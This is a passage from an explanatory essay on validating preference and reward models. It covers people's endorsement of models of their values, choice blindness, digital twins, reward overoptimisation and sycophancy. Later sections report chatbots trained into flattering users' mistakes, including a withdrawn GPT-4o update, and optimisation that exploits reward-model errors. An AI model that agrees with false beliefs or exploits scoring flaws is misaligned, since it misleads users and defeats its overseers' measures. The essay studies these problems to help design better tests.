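P18 had a moral reason for treating one child and two alike, so a model that didn't do the same would misrepresent one of P18's values. But a model that copies someone's process can also copy things they would rather it didn't. P5 had to choose between a patient with a dependant, who would gain 10 years, and a patient without one, who would gain 20. P5 decided by the years gained, "in a spot of indecisiveness". A model that learned to settle every hard case this way would copy how P5 handled that question, but P5 might prefer it to leave such cases to a doctor.

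### Using people's own accounts as the standard

To tell a moral reason from a way of coping, researchers have to ask the person, but people's accounts of how they decide are not always reliable. At the end of the kidney interviews, Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of decision strategies. Most said giving each feature a weight described their approach best, although half of the twenty participants had treated some features in ways a simple set of weights can't represent. Participants could say which features mattered more but couldn't give precise weights. In many cases they also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

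The reasons people gave while choosing were more informative. These reasons are still incomplete, because each participant made only three choices and may have been influenced by things they didn't mention. Explaining a choice can also change it. P8 and P11 revised their opinions about dependants when the interviewer asked for their reasons, so their interviews recorded views that were still developing.

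It therefore seems best to treat a stated rule as a hypothesis and test it on choices where the rule and the fitted model disagree. If the person follows the rule on those choices, the model should change. If she doesn't, she would have to say whether she described herself wrongly or believes in the rule and wants help to follow it, as R2 wanted his principles to overrule his own answers.

P18's rule needs this kind of test. P18 explained why one dependant and two should count the same, and added that the suffering in such cases was hard to weigh. Someone who says this may also treat one dependant and five the same, or may think five should count for more. The interviewer didn't ask about five dependants, so we don't know whether a model that gives the same points to a patient with one dependant and a patient with five would match P18's view.

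## Asking people whether the model represents them

If a model treats having one dependant the same as having five, a researcher could show it to P18 and ask whether that is right. Endorsement, unlike agreement, covers how the model works, including parts that hardly affect its predictions. For example, some participants in the food-charity study rejected learned models because the models gave steadily more points to larger organisations.

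A person is also entitled to reject a model, whether or not she is a good judge of her own mind. If a charity uses a model to vote in her name, the charity needs her permission, and she can withdraw it without proving that the model is wrong.

A person's verdict on whether a model represents her is evidence about the model, but rejection is stronger evidence than acceptance. Suppose half of all models are good, and people accept 90 per cent of the good ones and 60 per cent of the bad ones because most models look plausible. Her acceptance then raises the chance that her model is good from 50 to 60 per cent, while her rejection lowers it to 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the pattern will hold wherever people accept most of the models they see.

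A volunteer may also object to a weight in the model because it is accurate and embarrassing. If she favours nearby pantries out of habit, she may deny that distance matters so much to her. Her denial is a good reason to change the model if it should represent what she endorses, but not if it only has to predict her choices.

### Turning weights into sentences

Nobody can endorse or reject a list of 4,096 weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore developed a way to describe a model in ordinary language, using a second language model to find the qualities that people might care about:

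1. The language model reads 100 pairs of options, such as films, and gives five reasons why someone might choose each side. This produces 1,000 reasons.
2. It merges the reasons into recurring themes and condenses the themes into named dimensions, such as humour or emotional depth, with a description of each end of the scale.
3. It compares pairs of options on each dimension and judges which has more of that quality. It makes every comparison twice, with the order swapped, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the consistent judgements into a score for each option.
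4. A regression finds the combination of the 4,096 numbers that best reproduces the scores on each dimension.

For their experiments, the researchers kept ten dimensions for films and ten for moral dilemmas, so in each case the preference model needs only ten weights, one for each named dimension. The dimensions for dilemmas include moral integrity, privacy and adherence to tradition.

Because the dimensions have names, participants can correct the model during the survey. After each choice, they see statements about the three dimensions on which the two options differ most, such as "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity". In one version they affirm or remove each statement, and in the other they can change its strength, which for films has five levels from "prefer to skip" to "love". Someone who picked an action comedy for the jokes can therefore indicate that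 the action was not a reason for the choice.

The computer averages this feedback for each dimension and counts a removed statement as zero. Suppose action comes up four times, and the participant's choices suggest values of 2, 2, 1 and −1. If she affirms all four, the average is 1. If she removes the two highest, it is 0. The computer then looks for the weights θ that minimise

−Σ log σ(θ·(u_chosen − u_rejected)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²,

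where u lists an option's values on the ten dimensions and θ̄ contains the averaged feedback, rescaled to match the size of the weights fitted from choices alone. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry fit and the second discourages large weights. The third pulls the weights towards the feedback, and μ sets how strongly.

The participant can correct only what the ten dimensions cover. The film descriptions name the director and leading actors, but none of the dimensions is about either, so someone who picks films for their cast can't say so.

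### The two experiments

Wojtowicz and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and tested the method on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each participant made 20 choices. The dilemma group said which of two actions was more ethical or understandable, and the film group said which film they would rather watch right now.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to make choices only, to affirm or remove statements, or to select a level for each statement. They then compared two models for each participant. In the choices-only groups, one model used the ten named dimensions and the other used ten random combinations of the 4,096 numbers. In the editing groups, both models used the named dimensions, but only one used the participant's feedback.

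To measure accuracy, the software predicted each choice from the other nineteen. Participants in the editing groups also saw both models' profiles of them, with bar charts of their most and least valued dimensions, and rated on a six-point scale which profile was more accurate. Finally, everyone saw one prediction from each model, about different pairs, and rated how accurate each was. The software favoured pairs on which the models disagreed.

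The table gives two accuracy results because the researchers analysed the data twice. Participants judged profiles that a web page produced on the spot with fixed settings for λ and μ. For the main analysis, the researchers chose new settings. They tuned these on four fifths of the participants, measured accuracy on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every participant had been in a test group. They report the results for the fixed settings in an appendix.

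| Group | People | Accuracy gain, re-tuned | Accuracy gain, live | Preference for profile | Preference for prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, choices only | 153 | +8.1 (p < .0001) | +7.3 (p < .0001) | Not tested | +1.46 (p < .0001) |
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | 146 | +4.5 (p < .0001) | +1.8 (p = .012) | +0.47 (p = .001) | +0.43 (p = .025) |
| Dilemmas, select a level | 151 | +2.3 (p = .018) | +1.1 (p = .149) | +0.64 (p = .0001) | +0.81 (p = .0005) |
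| Films, choices only | 152 | +6.8 (p < .0001) | +4.6 (p = .004) | Not tested | +2.17 (p < .0001) |
| Films, affirm or remove | 151 | −0.7 (p = .84) | +0.1 (p = .65) | +1.07 (p < .0001) | +0.70 (p = .002) |
| Films, select a level | 146 | +2.6 (p = .004) | +0.5 (p = .65) | +1.37 (p < .0001) | +0.52 (p = .007) |

Accuracy gains are in percentage points, and positive numbers in the last two columns favour the model with named dimensions or feedback. The p-value, corrected for testing several groups, is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the method made no difference.

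Named dimensions clearly helped, at least compared with random ones. The benefit of feedback is harder to interpret, because some of the gain could come from the third term in the formula rather than from anything people said. Someone who affirms every statement adds no information beyond her choices, but that term still changes her model by pulling the weights towards the average qualities of the options she chose. Comparing the edited model with one that treated every statement as affirmed would separate the two effects.

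### A profile people preferred that predicted no better

Participants in the film experiment affirmed or removed statements. Their feedback didn't make the re-tuned model more accurate, but they clearly preferred the profile that used their feedback. The effect size Wojtowicz and colleagues report implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly −2 to +1 points for the change in accuracy, so a large improvement is unlikely.

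The −0.7 and the +1.07 describe different models, because participants never saw the re-tuned one. But the split remains with the live settings, where accuracy changed by +0.1, and it appears in more of the groups. Participants preferred the edited profile in all four editing groups, but with the live settings only those who affirmed or removed statements about dilemmas had a clear gain in accuracy.

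The participants may have been right to prefer these profiles. When two dimensions overlap, as action and visual spectacle probably do in films, feedback can show which of them a person cares about. That may change her profile a lot without much effect on her predicted choices. Participants also chose what to watch "right now", which depends on their mood, while the profile may describe more lasting tastes.

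But participants had just spent 20 rounds approving or removing statements about themselves. A profile based on those responses would look familiar and consistent with what they had said, even if they had approved the statements without much thought. Having participants compare the profiles several weeks later, when they had forgotten most of their responses, would help show whether they recognized their tastes or just remembered their responses.

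The comparison question was also a forced choice, since its six-point scale had no midpoint. The results are group averages, so they don't show whether the people whose profiles predicted their answers best also liked their profiles most. Wojtowicz and colleagues have released the participants' data, so another researcher could check this.

### Accepting the opposite of one's own opinion

Strong experimental evidence supports the worry that people approve statements too easily. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Half rated general principles, and the others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight terrorism.

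The questionnaire was on a clipboard, with some statements printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the board and exposed the opposite statements underneath, next to their own ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that email surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

The researchers asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. The experimenter also restated each opinion as a question, giving participants a second chance to notice the reversal. Even so, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed opinion. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged the explanations, and all three agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued at least once for the opposite of their original answer.

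This phenomenon is called choice blindness. It also occurred on topics where people had strong views. The undetected reversals moved people's ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Participants noticed reversals of strong opinions more often, but they still missed 31 per cent of reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals.

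Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that these people had no real attitudes, since that would mean much of the Swedish public had no views on the country's most visible moral debates. They suggest that people's attitudes may instead be flexible and open to change. Some participants may also have accepted the answers because the paper carried their own marks, and it is reasonable to trust a written record over one's memory of a questionnaire.

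That explanation doesn't help much with preference models, because they come with the same kind of authority. A participant told that a profile is based on her own choices has a reason to believe it and to look for ways it is true. The pre-selected statements in the film experiment also encouraged this kind of search. Hall and colleagues' result suggests that a participant would often accept a weight with the wrong sign, though less often if it concerned something she felt strongly about.

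Showing someone a wrong model of her preferences might change them. Taya, Gupta and colleagues note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) that in earlier experiments, people came to like an option more after a researcher had secretly substituted it for the one they chose. If seeing the model has the same effect, her later agreement with it would partly result from having seen it.

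### Descriptions that fit everyone

People can also accept a profile that contains nothing specific to them. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer described giving a personality test to 39 of his students. A week later, each received a written sketch of their personality and rated how well it described them, from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.26. Forer had given all the students the same sketch, which he had put together mostly from an astrology book. One of its statements was that the reader has a great need to be liked.

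The students were partly right, because most people do want to be liked. But they mistook a true description for evidence that the test had revealed something about them. In a 1985 review of later experiments, Dickson and Kelly concluded that people accept such a description more readily when it is flattering and when they believe it was written for them.

People could endorse a preference model's profile of them because it fits almost everyone. If nearly all volunteers care about need and dislike long drives, a profile saying so will seem accurate to each of them. To learn whether a volunteer's endorsement reflects anything specific to her own model, researchers have to find out whether she would also endorse someone else's.

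### Mistakes about one's own reasons

Asking for reasons doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and explained their choice. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

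Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with plausible theories about what causes such behaviour, because they can't observe the mental process behind it. On that view, someone who says a model has her reasons right may only mean that the reasons sound sensible.

Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in a 2014 review that the stockings experiment shows less than this. Shoppers probably examined the stockings from left to right and compared each pair with the one before. If the last pair seemed slightly better, they chose it for that reason and reported the reason correctly. Position influenced their impression, but they didn't need to know that to know why they chose the pair.

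People also seem better at noticing when a choice presented as theirs is not the one they made if someone helps them describe their choices. In the first choice-blindness experiment, participants picked which of two faces they found more attractive, and were sometimes handed the other photograph through a card trick. They failed to notice 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, an interviewer helped participants describe some of their choices, and with that help they noticed 80 per cent of the swaps.

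These experiments give good reason to doubt people's quick agreement that a model represents them, and to have people describe how they decide before they see the model's output. They don't show that people know nothing about their values.

### AI twins that seem lifelike

Some researchers ask people to judge their own "digital twin", an AI system that imitates them. *CogniPair* (2025) describes twins based on a personality test in which people make choices in an adventure story. Twenty participants watched recordings of their twins on simulated speed dates. They gave the twins' behaviour an average rating of 5.6 out of 7 for faithfulness, and agreed with 74 per cent of the twins' choices.

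The researchers compared the 5.6 with the scale's neutral point of 4. This shows that participants were positive about their twins, which is unsurprising given Forer's experiment. The ratings would show that the twins captured something individual only if participants also rated a stranger's twin lower. Likewise, the 74 per cent means little unless we know how often people would have agreed with an AI character that had no information about them.

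*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a larger study, suggests that the difference could be small. It compared digital twins' answers with those of the people they imitated, across many subjects. The twins captured individuals only minimally better than "empty personas", which are given no information about the person. They were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The study didn't measure endorsement, so we don't know how those people would have felt about their twins. But if a twin and an empty persona behave almost alike, a person's approval of the twin is weak evidence that it has learned her values.

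### What 93 per cent felt represented by

The widely reported success of *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) is based on a different kind of judgement, which is how well a written statement captures a person's opinion. The researchers asked 100 Americans to write about how far chatbots should adapt to individual users, and a language model condensed their opinions into five statements. The researchers showed these to a new sample of 100 people and matched each statement to a fifth of them. Seventy-five said their assigned statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly".

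Participants in this trial judged statements that the language model had written from other people's opinions, so none of them judged a model of themselves. The result is evidence that the five statements together covered the range of views well, which was the method's purpose. It doesn't show that the language model had learned what any individual valued.

Matching people to statements also raises the scores. In a later trial on abortion, Fish and colleagues again produced five statements, and 100 new people rated how well each captured their view, from 0 to 6. The researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 people, 54 had given their assigned statement the top rating and 30 the next highest.

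Suppose instead that 100 people rated five statements at random, with all seven ratings equally likely. If we counted only each person's highest rating, about 54 people would have given the top rating and 28 the one below, which is practically the same result. Assigning equal numbers of people to the statements would lower these figures slightly.

The real participants were not answering at random. In the group whose opinions the language model had summarised, it correctly predicted which of two ratings would be higher 86.7 per cent of the time when they differed. The calculation still shows how much of the score can come from choosing the best of five, which is why the score needs something to compare it with.

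Fish and colleagues provided a comparison in the abortion trial. They gave all the original opinions to GPT-4o and asked it directly for five statements, without their more elaborate method. The same 100 people rated these too:

| Rating of the assigned statement | Full method | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" (6) | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" (5) | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" (below 3) | 1 | 3 |

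The full method did only slightly better, so most of people's feeling of being represented evidently didn't depend on it. A broad statement in favour of legal abortion can satisfy many people who would disagree about time limits or parental consent.

The part of the system most like a preference model predicts each person's ratings. Its predictions of ratings it hadn't seen were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. Participants never judged those predictions, so the 93 per cent doesn't apply to them.

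### Testing endorsement with a foil

A better test gives the person a believable alternative. A foil model is one that isn't her own, shown beside hers to find out whether she can tell them apart. The choice of foil determines what she has to notice:

| Foil | What choosing her own model over it suggests |
|---|---|
| The average of everyone's models | Her model contains something particular to her that she recognises |
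| Another person's model that predicts her answers almost as well | She recognises her own priorities, beyond what both models get right |
| Her own model with one important weight reversed | She would notice a serious error in it |

The test is too easy if the comparison model has absurd weights. In the film experiment, participants strongly preferred predictions based on named dimensions to predictions based on random ones, but this shows only that they can tell a sensible model from a nearly meaningless one.

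Before seeing either model, the person should describe what matters to her and how she makes difficult choices. She should also answer some questions on which the two models disagree. If she sees the predictions first, they may influence her. This could have happened when Wojtowicz and colleagues asked people to rate predictions they had already read.

The researcher then shows both models in random order and in the same format, without saying where they came from or how accurate they are. People can still tell unlabeled models apart if one has straight lines and the other has steps, as in the food-charity study. The researcher who presents the models shouldn't know which is which, since her manner could reveal it.

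The person should see how each model handled the questions on which the two models disagreed, alongside her own answers. She can say that she prefers one model, that both represent her equally well, or that neither does. She should also mark any weight that she thinks doesn't reflect her values and explain why. Asking which model she would pick if she had to choose still lets the researcher compare people's choices with chance.

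If 15 people each choose between their own model and a foil, and 12 pick their own, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is

(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 2¹⁵ = 576 / 32,768,

or about 1.8 per cent. The numbers in brackets are the ways in which 12, 13, 14 or all 15 people could choose correctly. With 11 correct choices the probability would be 5.9 per cent.

A result of 12 out of 15 shows that people in the group can recognise their models better than chance, but not that all 12 recognised theirs. If nine people recognised their models and the other six guessed, we would expect three of the guessers to be right, for the same total of 12. To test one person, a researcher could place her model among nine decoys, so that she would have only a one in ten chance of guessing correctly.

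Fifteen people are also too few to detect moderate recognition reliably. If each person had a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly, the group would make at least 12 correct choices only about 30 per cent of the time. With 50 people, the threshold could be 32 correct choices. People who were guessing would reach it about 3 per cent of the time, and people with a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly would reach it about 86 per cent of the time.

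A few weeks later, the researcher should repeat the comparison with the models in a new order and the same information hidden. If the person now picks the foil, the researcher should put little trust in her first endorsement until she can explain the change. If she picks her own model again but still rejects one of its weights, that is a reason to correct the weight, even if the model predicts her answers well.

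## Testing the model on the decisions it will make

A person may correctly recognise her own values in a model and still get poor decisions from it once it starts choosing for her. In most tests so far, the model scores a pair of options that somebody else picked. A model that makes decisions has to search all the available options and take the one with the highest score. An option can score highest because it is good or because the model overrates it, and the more options the model searches, the more likely it is to find one it overrates.

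### Choosing the top option when errors are normal

Suppose a volunteer's true value for each option and the model's score both follow bell curves and are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If she always answers according to her true values, the model agrees with her on a random pair with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Agreement of 90 per cent therefore means a correlation, ρ, of about 0.95. If an option's score is s standard deviations above average, its true value is, on average, ρs standard deviations above average. The highest of 100 scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the true value of the model's choice is about 0.95 × 2.5, or 2.4, standard deviations above average. Her own favourite would be 2.5 above. The model's choice gives her 95 per cent of what she could have gained over a random pick, and the proportion is the same for ten options or ten thousand.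 It falls to 81 per cent at 80 per cent agreement, and to only 59 per cent at 70 per cent agreement.

The winning score will still be too high. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that if a score equals the true value plus independent normal noise, each extra point of score adds on average only

Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise))

points of value. With a correlation of 0.95 this fraction is about 0.90, so an option that scores ten points above average is worth about nine. The volunteer may be a little disappointed, but a higher score still means a better option on average.

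### Rare but very large errors

That result depends on the bell curve, which makes huge errors very rare. Suppose a second model scores 999 of every 1,000 options perfectly and adds an enormous bonus to the other one, chosen at random. The bonuses vary so much in size that they outweigh any difference in value. This model agrees with the volunteer on 99.9 per cent of random pairs and has about a 95 per cent chance of making no mistakes in a test of 50 questions. But if its search includes any options with a bonus, it picks the one with the largest bonus, which is on average no better than an option chosen at random.

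| Number of options | Gain kept with normal errors (90% agreement) | Gain kept with rare large errors (99.9% agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 95% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 95% | Almost none |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out when this happens in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose the errors are independent of value, meet a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and have a sufficiently heavier tail than the values do. Then the average value of the selected options falls back to the average of all options as the score needed for selection rises.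 If the errors are independent of value but their tail shrinks faster than any exponential, the average value of the selected options rises without limit, provided that value has no upper limit.

Chatbot developers try to limit such errors by penalising a chatbot for moving away from the version they started with. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the chatbot's responses have shifted. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a chatbot's average score can be as high as you like while its penalty is as close to zero as you like.

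For example, suppose the original chatbot gives a response scoring above x with probability 1/x³. A new version responds as the original does 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise gives a response that scores above 10,000. This raises its average score by at least 10 points, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.02. Always taking the higher-scored of two responses from the original would produce a KL divergence about ten times as large. The proof shows that such chatbots exist, but training may not find one.

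Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that an open reward model gave to 16,000 chatbot responses. The scores looked light-tailed, and a search for extreme scores found none worth exploiting. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible responses, so it couldn't rule such scores out.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either, if they depend on an option's true value. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, a model scores very good and very bad options perfectly but makes large errors, in both directions, on ordinary ones. With enough options, the top score will almost always go to an ordinary option that the model has greatly overrated.

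One remedy is to cap the scores so that no single error has too much effect. The food charity's Borda vote has a similar effect, because a model's first choice earns the same points however high the model scores it. But a cap can also hide real differences. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program that would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if its rewards were capped.

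### Why a low average error is not enough

Regret is the loss from taking the model's choice instead of the best available one. A model can have a low average error on its data and still cause high regret, because the average gives little weight to options that rarely appear. If the average squared error is ε², the model's error on an option that makes up a share q of the data can be as large as ε/√q.

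Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and the model's root-mean-square error is 0.01. The model could still be wrong by 1 about an option that appears once in 10,000 examples, giving a worthless option the top score. If every option the model might choose makes up at least 1 per cent of the data, no error can exceed 0.1, and the model's choice is at most 0.2 worse than the best. A low average error is therefore reassuring only if the data include enough examples of every option the model might choose.

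*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. It proves that the regret depends on N, on the reward model's error ε, and on how well the chatbot's usual responses cover the good ones. Even with a suitable N, the smallest regret that can be guaranteed shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), so making it ten times smaller requires an error about 32 times smaller.

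### The first measurements of overoptimisation

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the range in which raising a model's score lowers the true value. Gao and colleagues had measured it in language models in 2022. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true values. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of them. They then used the smaller models to train chatbots or to pick the best of up to 60,000 responses.

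At first the true score rose along with the smaller model's score. Later the smaller model's score continued to rise while the true score fell. For best-of-N selection, the true gain closely followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain is greatest at d = α/2β and has disappeared at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence did no more than stop the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

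Independent normal noise can't explain the fall, since under such noise a higher score always means a higher average value. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, a reward model may continue to give them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. The same decline appears in methods that train no separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

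The large reward model always gave the same answer to the same question and had no values of its own. The experiment therefore shows how far training can depart from a set of ratings, but it doesn't measure any gap between the ratings and what people want.

### Whether accuracy predicts how a trained chatbot behaves

More recent experiments have tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how useful it will be. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a test of 1,865 prompts, most of which require a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. They then had 113 reward models each choose from 16 responses to questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Average results on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.87.

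The test was a much poorer guide to training. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train a chatbot with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Very low test scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse chatbots. These had started from a different model than the chatbot did, or had learned from different prompts.

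In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, again using a separate reward model as the ground truth. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

They explain that training makes a response more likely when its score is above the chatbot's current average, and does so faster if the chatbot already gives that response often. Suppose an excellent response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all others −1. If the mediocre response is much more common at the start, the chatbot soon gives almost nothing else, and may take a very long time to find the excellent one. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1 avoids this delay, so it trains the chatbot faster even though its ranking is less accurate. Overrating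 a poor response is more dangerous, since the chatbot may learn to give it.

Shang and colleagues therefore tried a measure that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected responses score below the chatbot's average. It usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy did, but it still didn't predict them well.

The two studies define success differently, so their correlations aren't directly comparable. Still, it makes sense that an accuracy test would be a better guide to picking from 16 responses than to training, because picking can only return something the chatbot already writes, while training changes what it writes.

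### Sycophancy learned from ratings

Even a reward model that predicts ratings perfectly can train a chatbot to do something people would not want on reflection, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong, which is a form of sycophancy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts how OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after it made the model excessively flattering.

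*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a slight bias in ratings can grow. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake 20 per cent of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one 55 per cent of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model that learns this preference exactly will score agreement 0.2 points higher. If the responses don't differ in any other way that affects the score, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2β), where β measures how strongly the training favours high scores.

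| Strength of training (β) | How often the chatbot agrees with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

To find out how common such a bias is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a response. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scored response from larger and larger sets made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

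Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, give reasons not to blame raters in general. They used a language model to grade how agreeable responses were in three collections of human ratings. The share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference for agreeable responses was often strongest where the user was right.

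When the user made a false claim about a moral or personal matter, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries to study diverse values. The bias can therefore be strong on some questions even when the average is small, and it may depend on who gives the ratings and what they think their task is.

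Information about the user can also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before her question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 language models. Anyone who gives a chatbot a description of a person's values should check whether it then agrees more with that person's mistakes.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.2 would keep agreement at 20 per cent however strong the training. They prove that the penalty changes the trained chatbot as little as possible while preventing any increase in sycophancy, but they haven't tested it in training. The penalty also depends on reliably detecting such agreement, and the chatbot could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Bhattacharjee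 and colleagues suggest changing the ratings instead by recruiting more representative raters and balancing the kinds of claims they see.

### Questions from the top of the ranking

If a model will choose for someone, researchers need to test it on the options it would choose. For the food charity, a researcher could take recent donations, have the model rank every eligible recipient for each one, and pair the top recipient with another picked at random. The volunteer then says which should get the food, without knowing which one the model ranked first. The researcher mixes these pairs with pairs in which both recipients are picked at random, and compares how often the model and the volunteer agree on each kind.

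If the model's errors are normal, agreement should be higher on the new questions, because the top option is usually much better than a random one. The two imaginary models from earlier give very different results when each top option comes from a fresh set of 1,000:

| Model's errors | Agreement on random pairs | Agreement when the top option faces a random one |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | Over 99% |
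| Rare but very large | 99.9% | 68% |

Fifty questions of the new kind would be enough to reveal the second model's flaw, since it would get about 16 of them wrong, but fifty random pairs probably wouldn't reveal it.

The researcher should also pair the model's choice with the dispatcher's, to see whether the model would improve on current practice. Agreement may be lower on these pairs even if the model is good, because both options are likely to be strong. The noise ceiling therefore has to be estimated by repeating questions of this kind. The volunteer should also be able to answer that neither recipient is suitable, or the test will miss cases where even the model's best recommendation is bad.

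The test donations should resemble those the model will handle in season, neighbourhood and type of food. A random sample shows how well the model will usually do. A separate set of unusual or high-stakes cases, such as a truckload of meat on a holiday, shows whether it fails where a mistake would matter most. For a chatbot, the test should include responses the chatbot wrote after training, since its earlier version may never have produced anything like them.

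Engineers in other fields already use parts of this test. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026), a study of computer-chip layout, selects a reward model by how often it scores an expert's move above randomly chosen legal moves. This tests the top of the ranking, but random moves may be easy to beat. Adding moves that the reward model itself scores highly would make the test harder. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026), a study of robot training, separately measures reward prediction, selection of the best candidate, and the trained robot's success. It also checks the candidates with the highest predicted scores.

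Researchers don't yet know which questions best predict the results of training. Shang and colleagues' measure supports paying more attention to errors among high-scored responses. But when they gave more weight to the responses a chatbot was likely to produce, the predictions didn't consistently improve. Until researchers know which questions to use, it is safer to have people also judge the trained system's choices.

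### What to change after a failed test

A model that fails at the top of a long ranking may still be useful for a narrower job. The imaginary model with rare large errors keeps 99 per cent of the possible gain when it chooses among ten options, so a dispatcher could name ten suitable recipients and let it pick one. The model could also shortlist its ten highest-scored options out of 1,000. On average, one of the ten would be there because of a bonus and the rest would be among the best available, so a dispatcher who spotted that one would lose very little.

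A dispatcher's review is a safeguard only if she can overrule the model, as 412 Food Rescue's plan allowed. Even then, she may accept whatever is at the top of the list on a busy day. She needs to see the recommendation and the facts behind it, with enough time to consider them before the food leaves. The charity can check whether the safeguard works by counting how often dispatchers reject recommendations that the volunteers judged to be bad. The people whose models vote should also be able to challenge a decision, since a dispatcher may not notice that it conflicts with their values.

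Nobody can review every response from a chatbot in this way. Its developers can instead stop training it when people no longer judge its responses to be improving, even if the reward model's score is still rising.

The failed questions are also useful for refitting because they show the model's errors on the options it is most likely to choose. Refitting will change the model's top options, so the refitted model needs a new test. Gao and colleagues estimate that regularly training a new reward model on fresh feedback improves the true score in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. This estimate assumes every round behaves alike, and refitting would not remove the part of the loss that comes from ordinary noise.

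Refitting the model on more data won't fix some failures. More answers won't supply a fact that nobody recorded, such as which pantries have refrigerators, and more ratings from people who favour agreement will teach a chatbot the same bias. The designers then have to change the features, the questions or the raters. Until they do, they should use the model only for the kinds of decisions on which it passed.
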